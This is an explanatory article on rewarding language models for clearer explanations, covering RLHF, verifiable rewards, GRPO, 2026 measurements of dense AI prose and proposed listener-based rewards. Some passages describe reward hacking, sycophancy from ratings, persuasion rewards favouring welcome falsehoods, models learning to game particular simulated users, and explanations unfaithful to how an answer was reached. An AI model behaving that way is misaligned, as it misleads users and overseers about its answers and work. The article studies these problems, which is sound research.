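# Training language models on conversational feedback to make their explanations clearer

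## How language models are trained and what makes an explanation opaque

Training on conversational feedback is a proposed way to get AI language models to explain their answers more clearly. It would reward a model both for being right and for how well its explanation helped the listener, which could be a person or a program. For example, the reward could depend on whether the listener could then solve a similar problem.

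The proposal responds to a complaint that recent models often solve hard problems but explain them in prose that people struggle to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that models overuse constructions linked to difficult reading. An engineer who fine-tunes Anthropic's Claude models has suggested a broadly similar remedy. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), the engineer said that the more a developer trains a model on mathematics and code, the more the developer needs to reward concise explanations that people can easily understand. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a related training method, rewards a reply for its contribution to the success of the whole conversation, so a clarifying question can count as a good reply even though it delays the answer.

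### Policies, rewards and human feedback

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a model that continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the privileges of farmers under plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

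Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes something, a scoring procedure assigns the text a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Researchers call the model the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing what to write, and they call the number the reward. The algorithm has no other information about what the developers want, so if the reward favors text they don't want, training makes that text more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

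Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices instead, in three steps:

1. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. The policy trains against the reward model, which can score far more answers than people could read.

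(Lambert counts differently, taking the earlier stage that teaches a model to follow instructions as the first step and merging the comparisons with the reward model.)

The reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal rewards should each win 50% of comparisons. An answer one point ahead should win 73%, and an answer two points ahead should win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices.

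OpenAI did much of the early work on language models, and its results clearly show how a model picks up the tastes of its judges. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the people comparing summaries had instructions only to ensure accuracy. They preferred summaries made of sentences copied from the source, and the models learned to copy. A year later, for *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) trained on their comparisons beat a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The contractors also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. Raters preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time,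 and 65% once OpenAI controlled for length, so length explained less than half of the gain.

OpenAI brought the method to a commercial product, InstructGPT, described in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI also reported a drawback it called an alignment tax, in which training only on customers' tasks could make the model worse at some academic language tasks. Mixing in a little of GPT-3's original training data removed most of this loss. Training for clarity raises a similar concern, that explanations might become less correct.

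RLHF rewards what people like when they compare answers. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in remarks that Simon Willison reproduced, called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people rather than for solving the problem. This gap matters for explanations because a reader can enjoy one, rate it highly and still be unable to use it.

### Rewards from automatic checks

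Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) uses a program instead of a reward model to score answers when a program can do so. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) gives the examples of checking for an exact match with a known answer in mathematics and running code against a set of test cases. Lambert, whose team coined the term in 2024, describes RLVR as the newest type of post-training, the stages that follow next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for the initial training of its base model. Developers have since devoted a larger share of computing to reinforcement learning.

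An appealing but incorrect answer is less likely to mislead an automatic check than a human rater, but the check can still be wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, which can happen if the checker accepts some incorrect answers. They also show that the observations available during such training are in general not enough to detect these errors. Their correction also needs data from audits, in which someone establishes whether an accepted answer was correct.

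The more basic limitation of verifiable rewards is that they usually capture a narrow notion of quality, even where checking is possible. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes this point and therefore treats training with such rewards as a complement to RLHF. There is no test suite for clarity, and *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* describes good writing as "quite difficult to specify and even harder to verify".

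The consequence for explanations is easy to see in the arithmetic of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, which came from the 2024 DeepSeekMath work. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the others. In the form given by *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, the score of answer *i* is

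A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem. Two are correct and receive a reward of 1, and two are wrong and receive 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one scores −1. The algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If one correct answer has a clear explanation and the other a nearly unreadable one, both still score +1, and training reinforces them equally.

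If all four answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the formula to avoid dividing by zero.) Once a model reliably solves a problem, therefore, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't influence how it explains the solution. Favoring clear explanations over unreadable ones would require another reward.

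Clark and colleagues speculate that models' prose has become dense because the move to verifiable rewards removed human raters from the process. They reason that raters exert some pressure towards successful communication simply because they have to read what they judge. This fits the arithmetic above, but a reward that does not depend on clarity would not by itself make a model's writing obscure. There must also be some other pressure, such as a limit on length.

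Both RLHF and GRPO commonly include a brake known as the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for drifting away from the wording habits of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. In RLHF the policy maximizes, on average over its own answers,

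r − β · log(p_new / p_start),

where p_new is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs 2.3β, the natural logarithm of ten being about 2.3. GRPO adds the divergence directly to the quantity that the algorithm optimizes, and leaves the reward itself alone.

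In its summarization work, OpenAI trained policies with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the starting model, and asked people to judge the results. Past a certain point, further optimization against the reward model made the summaries worse. One summary, of a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered if it was too late to take up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and deteriorates from there. The penalty guards against this because the starting model would almost never write such a sentence. But it does not favour clarity as such, so if the starting model already writes in a cramped style, the penalty helps to preserve that style.

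### The chain of thought and the final answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The usual training setup appears in *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text. The model puts its reasoning between a pair of markers and its answer in a box, and a program compares the boxed answer with the known one. The reward depends only on that comparison, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to the right answer.

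The explanation that a user reads is normally part of the final answer, which the model writes after its chain of thought. The explanation can leave out steps, reorder them or present a neater route than the chain of thought took. The final answer may be easy to read even when the chain of thought is unreadable, or the reverse, so a developer who wants clearer explanations has to decide which text to reward.

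GRPO gives every token in a successful response the same score, so training reinforces a stray phrase as much as the decisive step next to it. This may be one source of the strange passages in some chains of thought. In the discussion under *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, a commenter with a forthcoming paper on the subject suggests that the odd tokens are not causally part of the reasoning but have become indirectly useful, so that removing them would make performance worse, "though not much worse". This interpretation is unsettled, but if it is right, even the complete chain of thought is an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer.

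### Legibility, checkability and faithfulness

People call an explanation opaque when they cannot follow it, when they cannot check it, or when it is wrong about where the answer came from. Suppose someone asks a model for the last digit of 7^100, and the model replies that it is 1 because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4. This is a good explanation, but it could go wrong in any of these three separate ways while the answer stayed at 1.

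The model might have written "order-4 orbit mod 10, zero-residue exponent, hence 1". The reasoning is the same and it is correct, but most people could not follow it. The explanation is less legible, meaning it is harder for the intended reader to follow. Unfamiliar mathematics is one cause of poor legibility, and invented phrases are another. *When Students Write with AI* (2026) identifies the phrase "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop" in a student's research paper as an AI coinage. The reader has to work out how the three nouns relate to see that the phrase refers to an ordinary idea, an engineering design workflow.

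How easy an explanation is to read depends on the reader. A number theorist would understand the line about orbits at a glance. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says that the compressed English of coding agents, with terms like "gated on" and "load-bearing", is surprisingly hard for newcomers, but that people who work with the agents every day come to read it easily. People can also find an explanation easy to read without learning much from it. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 118 people that measured whether models express their reasoning in ways that people can understand and learn from.

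Alternatively, the model might have written that the last digits of powers of 7 follow a repeating pattern, and that the pattern gives 1 for the hundredth power. The wording is plain, but the sentence would read just as smoothly with a 3 in place of the 1, and the reader would have no way to notice the error. This explanation lacks checkability, which is how reliably a reader can use an explanation to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The original reply is checkable because anyone can multiply out 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 and count in fours.

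An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what actually produced the answer. Suppose the model gave the good explanation, with the full cycle of digits, but took its answer from a memorized list of solved exercises. The mathematics would be correct, and a reader could follow and check it, but the explanation would be false as an account of what the model did. If the next question asked for the last digit of 7^102, the stated method would give 9. A model that had relied on its memory of the first exercise might well get this wrong, and a reader who trusted the explanation would not expect that.

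Fixing one of these faults can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Rewriting the line about orbits in everyday words makes it more legible, but if the rewrite drops the list of digits, readers can no longer check it. Training for checkability can also fail to help people when the checker is a model, because a model may easily verify the compressed line that people still can't follow. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to reward through a listener's reactions, because the listener sees only the text. A student who learns the four-digit cycle from the model's reply will do equally well on the next exercise whether the model used the cycle or had memorized the answer.

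## The 2026 evidence that AI text has become harder to read

Users were complaining about the prose of recent models before anyone had measured it. In June, a post on slhck.info (2026) gave examples of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's models, including "the prior runs the other way". Clark and colleagues published the most detailed measurements in October. They counted sentence features that psycholinguists had already linked to slower or more effortful reading in text from 14 models. They didn't test the text on readers, so their evidence about legibility depends entirely on the earlier research on each feature.

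### The constructions they counted

Clark and colleagues open with a parody sentence that "is quietly eating its own reader-patience budget" and contains most of the constructions they study.

"Reader-patience budget" is a noun stack, which they define as three or more nouns in a chain of modification. English doesn't mark which nouns in a stack belong together, so the reader has to work it out. They cite the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which is about a squad helping the victim of a dog bite but can also be read as a squad helping a dog to bite someone. After one coding task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reported a fix to "absolute dotfile backup path handling". A reader who knows that dotfiles are hidden configuration files can work out that this means how the program handles absolute paths when it backs them up.

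Denominal verbs are verbs made from nouns. Some are familiar, such as "bottle" in "bottle whiskey", but Claude Fable 5 told a user to "calendar it". A reader who expects "calendar" to be a noun has to reinterpret it partway through the sentence. "Put it in your calendar" is three words longer but avoids the problem.

The parody also makes a sentence the subject of "eats", a verb that normally needs a living subject. Clark and colleagues count verbs with this kind of mismatch, such as "bites" in "this asymmetry bites", which more plainly means that the asymmetry causes a problem. People use whether something is alive as a clue to who is doing what in a sentence. When the clue misleads them, recordings of brain activity can show a response that researchers associate with reanalyzing the sentence.

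In an object relative clause, as in "the house that the contractors built", the noun being described is the object of the clause's verb. These clauses are harder to read than subject relative clauses, as in "the contractors that built the house", possibly because the reader must hold "the house" in mind until reaching "built". Clark and colleagues count object relative clauses with "that" or "which" separately from those without. Omitting "that", as in "the house the contractors built", saves a word but removes the marker of where the clause begins.

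Clark and colleagues also measure the distance between grammatically linked words. Long gaps strain working memory. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, wrote that "the guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords", where eight words separate "guitar" from its verb, "teaches". Longer sentences have room for longer gaps, so the researchers compare sentences of similar length and then combine the results using the mix of lengths found in Wikipedia. This way, a model can't get a bad score just by writing long sentences.

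The remaining two measures concern unusual sequences of words, because people read predictable words faster. For example, in one coding conversation, Claude Opus 5 wrote four times that tests were "verified red", apparently meaning it had confirmed that they failed on the original code. The first measure is the number of adjacent word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection. The second is perplexity, which here measures how poorly a simple statistical model predicts each word from the two before it.

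Most of these constructions save words, so Clark and colleagues expected to find them in models trained under some pressure to be brief. A single instance is often harmless. Few readers would have trouble with two of their examples, an essay by the Chinese model GLM-5 in which a process "mirrors" real-world challenges and a chat reply that recommends "one of the best genres you could pick". The evidence is how often the constructions occur and how they pile up, as in the parody.

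### How they compared models with people

Nine of the models are at or near the frontier of ability: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are much smaller open models from the Llama and Olmo families. Clark and colleagues collected text in three settings.

- **Chat.** Twelve models each held ten conversations of up to 12 replies, on topics such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the user's messages.
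- **Coding.** The nine larger models each worked on five public code repositories, looking for bugs and fixing them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked questions in the role of the repository's owner. Clark and colleagues analyzed only the closing message of each turn and removed blocks of code, so the counts describe how models explained their work.
- **Essays.** All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, making 980 in total.

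For human writing, they used film and television subtitles (to match the chats), posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange (to match the coding messages) and 2,934 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, all of which had scored 5 or 6 out of 6. They also used Wikipedia as a further comparison.

Only the essays allow a direct comparison between models and people on denominal verbs, inanimate subjects and unusual word sequences. Clark and colleagues did not score the subtitles or the Stack Exchange posts on the first two measures, and they used both collections as the baseline for the third, so neither could be scored on it. Schoolchildren wrote the human essays, but the models were not asked to write like children, so some of the gap in rare word pairs might come from the models' more adult vocabulary.

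Styles are also hard to compare when the subject matter differs, as it does between a chat about renting a flat and a film script. To isolate style, Clark and colleagues paraphrased each sentence by machine-translating it into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it on your calendar", the model could have used the plainer phrase but did not. If a construction is common in the originals and rarer in the paraphrases, the model favored it, whatever the topic.

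Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so translating a vivid human writer's prose into Japanese and back would also remove some of its character. But the same procedure changed text from the small Llama models and two of the three small Olmo models least, so translation alone doesn't explain the changes in the frontier models' text. The method still can't distinguish unusual wording that is good from unusual wording that is tiresome.

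### What they found

All nine larger models used more inanimate subjects and more unusual word sequences than the human writers. In conversation, most of them also left longer gaps between linked words and used more noun stacks and more object relative clauses without "that".

The comparison with the paraphrases gave similar results. In all three settings, almost all of the larger models used more unattested word pairs and less predictable sequences than the round-trip paraphrases of their own sentences. The same was largely true of denominal verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that", but the models used fewer object relatives with "that" than the paraphrases did. This suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words, since simply using more complicated grammar should have made both forms more common.

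The effects were weaker in the essays. Gaps between linked words stayed the same or grew slightly longer after translation, and the number of noun stacks changed significantly for only two models. Clark and colleagues speculate that models develop dense writing habits over long exchanges, whereas each essay answered a single prompt. If so, measurements based on one-off answers will underestimate how hard a model is to follow in a long working session.

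The most suggestive evidence about training comes from three open Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion parameters: a base model, an instruct model trained to follow instructions, and a "think" model that reasons in a chain of thought before it answers. The effects on unusual word sequences grew from the base model to the instruct model to the think model, where they were as large as in the frontier models. Because the three models are the same size, size can't explain the increase. The base model can't hold a chat, so all three can be compared only on the essays. Their training also differs in several ways, so the pattern fits the idea that later training makes prose denser but doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

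The samples are small, with ten chats and five coding sessions per model, and all the text is in English. The significance tests for the paraphrase comparison do not correct for the number of comparisons. The study compares successive versions of only one model, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the later version's prose was easier to read by these measures. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings), and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in eight of those 19. The case that AI text *has become* harder to read therefore depends on the contrast between frontier models and older, smaller ones, and on users' memories.

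### Training a small model to be brief

Clark and colleagues suspected that models write densely because training rewards correct answers while discouraging long ones. They could not retrain a frontier model, so they tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

1. The model receives a record of an event and must express it in one sentence. A record might list the event "mail", the person "he", the object "a book" and the recipients "the kids".
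2. Two sentences are equally correct, "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids", and one is a token shorter. Training used three alternations of this kind. The other two turned on an optional "that", as in "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong". A fourth, "picked up the book" against "picked the book up", served as a control because both versions have the same length.
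3. For each record the model writes 16 sentences, and a program checks that every phrase is present and in its proper role.
4. The program computes the reward, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring sentences more likely.

The reward for a sentence is

R = c · f − λ · (number of tokens),

where c is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it has the right format and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the cost of each token. They tried λ = 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, each with and without a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Three runs of each combination made 24 in all.

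Suppose λ is 0.03 and the two sentences about the book take 7 and 8 tokens. Both are correct, so they earn 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 and 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. If the 16 attempts divide evenly between them, the average is 0.775, so each short sentence scores 0.015 above average and each long one 0.015 below. The common form of GRPO would divide these differences by their standard deviation, which is also 0.015, giving +1 and −1. Right and wrong answers get the same values in an evenly divided group. Clark and colleagues left out the division for this reason and used the small differences directly. If a developer uses the common form with even a tiny length penalty, problems that the model always solves will train it at full strength on length alone.

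The KL penalty limits the shift. For two equally correct sentences that differ by Δ tokens, Clark and colleagues derive the balance that training should reach:

log(p_short / p_long) = log(p_short / p_long in the original model) + λΔ/β,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty, 0.04 in these runs. Take a model that originally chose each version half the time, with a difference of one token. The formula predicts that it will settle on the short version 56% of the time when λ is 0.01, 68% when λ is 0.03 and 92% when λ is 0.1. Without a KL penalty β is zero and there is no such balance, so the preference can keep growing for as long as training continues.

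With the KL penalty, the short versions became gradually more common as the length penalty rose. Without the KL penalty, any length penalty made the model choose them almost every time. In both trained constructions with an optional "that", the model left the word out more than 98% of the time, whereas people are more likely to include it when what follows is hard to predict. The model still succeeded at its task because both versions counted as correct.

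Runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty ended up using the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Rewarding only correctness left the choice of wording to chance, and the length penalty pushed it toward the short version.

Clark and colleagues then tested constructions that were absent from training. The habit carried over to other uses of optional "that", such as "was sure (that) the door was locked". It carried over to only one of four unrelated choices of wording, between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house", and only in runs without a KL penalty. The model showed no new preference between active and passive sentences, or between "to" and "in order to". The fourth choice, between "all the cookies" and "all of the cookies", could hardly have shown an effect because the original model already chose the short form nearly every time.

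So penalizing length can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely, and some of the change extends beyond the sentences it was trained on. The experiment produced shorter sentences that are still clear, ordinary English, such as "knew the answer was wrong", and nothing like "calendar it" or "reader-patience budget". It remains a conjecture that the same penalty, applied to a much larger model over much longer training, would lead to prose that people can't follow.

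Clark and colleagues also conjecture that verifiable rewards are to blame, because they took human raters out of the process. One argument for this is that human raters tend to reward longer answers, as OpenAI's early summarization work also found, so RLHF is unlikely to have pushed models to compress their writing. Clark and colleagues add that limits on how much text a model can handle at once may have favored compression. But they did not observe the training of any frontier model, and they say a causal test would ideally follow such models through post-training.

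### Kernion's explanation

Jackson Kernion, the Anthropic engineer who called for more reward for readable explanations, does see that training, and he offered a different explanation a month before their paper. He was responding to the complaint that Claude's writing had declined since Opus 4.6. 凤凰网 reported on September 23 that, according to Kernion, work on later models had concentrated on mathematics and code, and those models had also been trained heavily to write technical explanations for other AI models. He considered this the main cause of the Claude style, because the models had learned to write for AI readers rather than for people.

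Kernion pointed out that language models have far more working memory than people and can pick up finer details. A text that a model reads easily can overload a person with information. Clark and colleagues similarly note that human memory fades with distance, while models can attend to everything in a long text. A model has little trouble with a noun stack or a long gap between subject and verb.

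Clark and colleagues propose that training stopped rewarding communication, which allowed prose to become dense. Kernion proposes instead that training did reward communication, but with the wrong audience. If Kernion is right, a developer who trains on conversational feedback with a model as the listener could reproduce the problem that the method is supposed to solve. The model being trained would learn to explain things well to a listener that doesn't need plain prose.

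Both processes may have contributed, and the published counts can't separate them because either could produce unusual phrases and stacked nouns. Kernion's account draws on inside knowledge but covers only Anthropic. Clark and colleagues found similar habits in models from OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI and in the Olmo reasoning model, so training Claude to write for other models can't fully explain these habits unless other developers did something comparable.

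The timing of the supposed decline is also hard to check. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives the release dates as April 16 for Opus 4.7, May 28 for Opus 4.8 and July 24 for Opus 5. The complaint on slhck.info dates from June, which fits a decline that began before Opus 5. But Clark and colleagues did not include Opus 4.6, 4.7 or 4.8, so their figures can't be used to test the claim that Opus 4.6 wrote better than the models that followed.

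### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Kernion also said that Anthropic had struck a better balance in Opus 5.5, and was happier with its writing than with that of any model since Opus 4.6, though without claiming that it wrote better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only the day before, so this was partly a company's employee praising its new product. Outside measurements do show a change. Besides the 19 of 21 comparisons by Clark and colleagues, there are figures from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. 杨 (2026), in *AI 写作特征减少*, reports that 10 of Arena's 12 measures of writing moved in the direction that Arena considers an improvement. The published figures include these:

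| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em-dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Average words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Average words per answer | 453 | 481 |

The fall in em-dashes is the most dramatic figure but probably the least important for legibility, since a comma or a full stop can replace a dash without making the idea any easier to understand. The shift to shorter sentences and longer answers is more interesting, because we would expect both if the model had begun to spread its information out. Longer answers also have a drawback. Maier notes that users had complained that Opus 5 buried answers in explanation, and Opus 5.5 writes more on average.

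Claude's word choice also moved closer to that of human writers. The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics, and measured how far each model's overall use of words diverged from the human writers'. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the divergence fell 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did. By contrast, Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) describes the word choice of OpenAI's GPT models as becoming less human, with GPT-6 Astra further from human writing. Human-like vocabulary is only a rough guide to clarity, however, because plenty of human writing is hard to follow.

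*AI writing has become harder to read* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) infers from the comparison of the two Opus models that readability is a training choice. Kernion's remarks about a better balance make this plausible, and Anthropic has continued to advertise clearer prose. Its November launch material for Claude Fable 5.2, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that testers found the model clearer than earlier Fable models.

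Opus 5.5's prose improved without any obvious loss of ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a test in which models had to cut loading times on every page of a web application. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the application behaved. But the two models differ in much more than their prose, so gains from other changes could hide a loss of ability caused by training for clarity. Measuring any such loss would require two versions of the same model, trained identically except for the reward for clarity.

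## What training on conversational feedback would involve

### Who has proposed it

Clark and colleagues cite an interview with Yuntian Deng in the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo News* (September 8, 2026) for the complaint that people struggle to understand AI text. Instead of changing the models, Deng built a translator for the compressed English of coding agents, with a dictionary of common expressions. Deng said that people who learn the style no longer have to keep asking an agent to explain itself more simply. Training on conversational feedback would start from those requests. Each request shows where an explanation failed, and a developer could use it to score the explanation.

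Clark and colleagues go only a little further, writing that it is "also possible to reward models for effective communication" and that future work could fit models' output to the needs of human readers, but they describe no method.

*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* comes closest to a full statement of this idea. It proposes tests of clear writing that developers could train their models to pass. A simple version would grade answers to existing technical summarization tests against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Skilled human writers might draw up a longer "constitution" of good communication. The post recommends a public test from an independent body over a developer's own test, because critics could accuse the developer of rewarding whatever style it already trains for.

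An earlier proposal, *Teaching Teachers How to Teach* (2025), would use reinforcement learning with several models at once to train "teachers" that write precise and efficient explanations. It was inspired by a 2023 experiment in which researchers used superhuman chess engines to teach new concepts to professional players, one of whom later became world champion. The experiment's methods would be hard to apply outside chess, but language models already reason in words, so the proposal is to train them to explain what they have learned.

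No known report describes a developer running the whole proposal, which would need a check on correctness, a listener and a reward that combines the two. However, OpenAI has trained models on other qualities that no test suite can measure. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen traits such as truthfulness, and saw improvements on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, and reproduced the core results, including in subject areas absent from training. Two other models improved much less, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and the limited room for improvement in newer models. They don't list clarity among the traits, but the result makes it more plausible that a developer could train for it.

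### Users' reactions and a listener's performance

"Conversational feedback" can mean feedback about a conversational agent, such as users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. It can also mean feedback from an agent that plays the listener, such as a second model that reads the explanation and then tries a related problem.

For the earlier question about the last digit of 7^100, a user might give the model's explanation five stars, but a listener agent would have to apply the method to a new problem, such as finding the last digit of 3^51. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, and 51 is three more than a multiple of 4, so a listener that has understood the method should answer 7. The rating measures whether the user liked the explanation, while the listener's answer gives some evidence of whether the listener learned from it.

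A listener agent can also judge an explanation by whether it is convincing. *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* proposes rewarding agents for persuading one another, which would force them to write reasoning that the others can follow. The post predicts that correct answers would win even without a reward for correctness, because agents should be able to argue for them more persuasively. Developers could then train on questions whose answers nobody knows, and could also reward correctness where they do know the answer.

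This depends on truth having an advantage in argument, which it probably does when the listener can check each step, as in the example with powers of 7. A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy* worries about cases where the truth differs from what the user will accept. A model can express an unwelcome truth and a welcome falsehood equally clearly, and the falsehood may be more persuasive. When it is, rewarding persuasion without separately checking correctness would train the policy to prefer the falsehood.

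### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants both a correctness check and a listener. One round of training might go like this:

1. The developer chooses a question with a known answer and a description of the listener. The question could be the last digit of 7^100, and the listener a student who can multiply but has never met modular arithmetic.
2. The policy writes several answers, say 16, each with an explanation.
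3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and records *c*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. A listener reads each explanation, without the policy's chain of thought, and reacts. If it asks a question, the policy replies and the conversation continues.
5. A scoring procedure turns the listener's reaction, or its performance on a new problem, into a clarity score *q* between 0 and 1.
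6. A formula combines *c* and *q* into a reward, *r*.
7. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and makes the better conversations more likely. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its original habits.

Hiding the chain of thought in step 4 is important. *Superhuman Articulacy* suggests that models write as if the reader had followed all their work because the AI judges that grade them in training often have. A judge that has read everything can fill in whatever a message leaves out, so the policy gains little by including it. One commenter wonders if models would write better for a judge that saw only a random fragment of the text, since every passage would then have to make sense on its own. Showing the listener exactly what the user will see is a milder form of the same idea.

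Human listeners could supply only a small part of the feedback. Samyani and Jozdien's run was modest by the standards of large developers, but its 100 training steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt, produced 51,200 attempts. At five minutes per attempt, human listeners would need about 4,300 hours. A developer would probably have to use models for most of the listening, or train a reward model to predict people's reactions, and use human listeners to check that the scores still match people's reactions.

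### Where the clarity score could come from

Ratings are the simplest signal to collect, but they reflect tone, length and agreement with the rater as well as clarity, so training on them can produce sycophancy. They are also noisy. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* reports that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, two hired raters agreed on which of two answers was better about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted people's choices about 70% of the time. The raters compared answers overall, and nobody tested whether they had understood the answers.

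A program could treat "what do you mean by that?" as evidence of a poor explanation. Such follow-up questions are already in the transcript, so collecting them requires no extra effort from the user. There would also be plenty of data. *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) summarizes a Stanford analysis of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's models. Something went wrong in 49.7% of them, and users tried to fix the problem 78.7% of the time.

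However, not every question indicates confusion. In the Stanford data, challenging the model's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time, and people usually need to follow at least some of an argument to challenge it. If every follow-up lowered the reward, the policy might learn to write explanations that give readers nothing to dispute. A lack of questions is also ambiguous, because the user may have understood everything or given up.

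A simulated user can produce unlimited ratings and questions, but the policy will adapt to that user's habits. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* speculates about what happens when developers buy training tasks from many vendors. Some tasks may include a detailed simulated user, some a crude one and some none, and the simulated users may reward different behavior. A model could learn to recognize each vendor's tasks and do whatever is rewarded there, or it could ignore the user and continue the task. The post has no direct evidence for this, but the concern applies to explanations too. If one simulated user rewards brevity and another rewards detail, the policy may learn to identify the simulator instead of learning to judge what a reader needs.

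Simulated users can also explain what was wrong with a response, which a score doesn't show. *More Than a Score* (Yin, 2026) uses such explanations to train a system that recommends products. A simulated user writes personalized comments on a candidate recommendation, and the policy uses them to refine it. GRPO then compares the original and refined candidates in a single group. This improved the accuracy and ranking of recommendations on three sets of Amazon reviews, and the trained system works without the simulated user. In the same way, a policy could use a comment such as "I don't know what an orbit is" to write a second explanation, which GRPO would compare with the first. Recommendations are easier to score than explanations, though, because the reviews record what each person chose.

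A judge with a rubric, usually another language model, doesn't have to take part in the conversation. For technical explanations, a rubric might ask these four questions:

- Does the explanation define every term that the reader may not know?
- Does it keep the same name for the same thing throughout?
- Does each step follow from the ones before it?
- Can someone understand it without having seen earlier drafts or other work?

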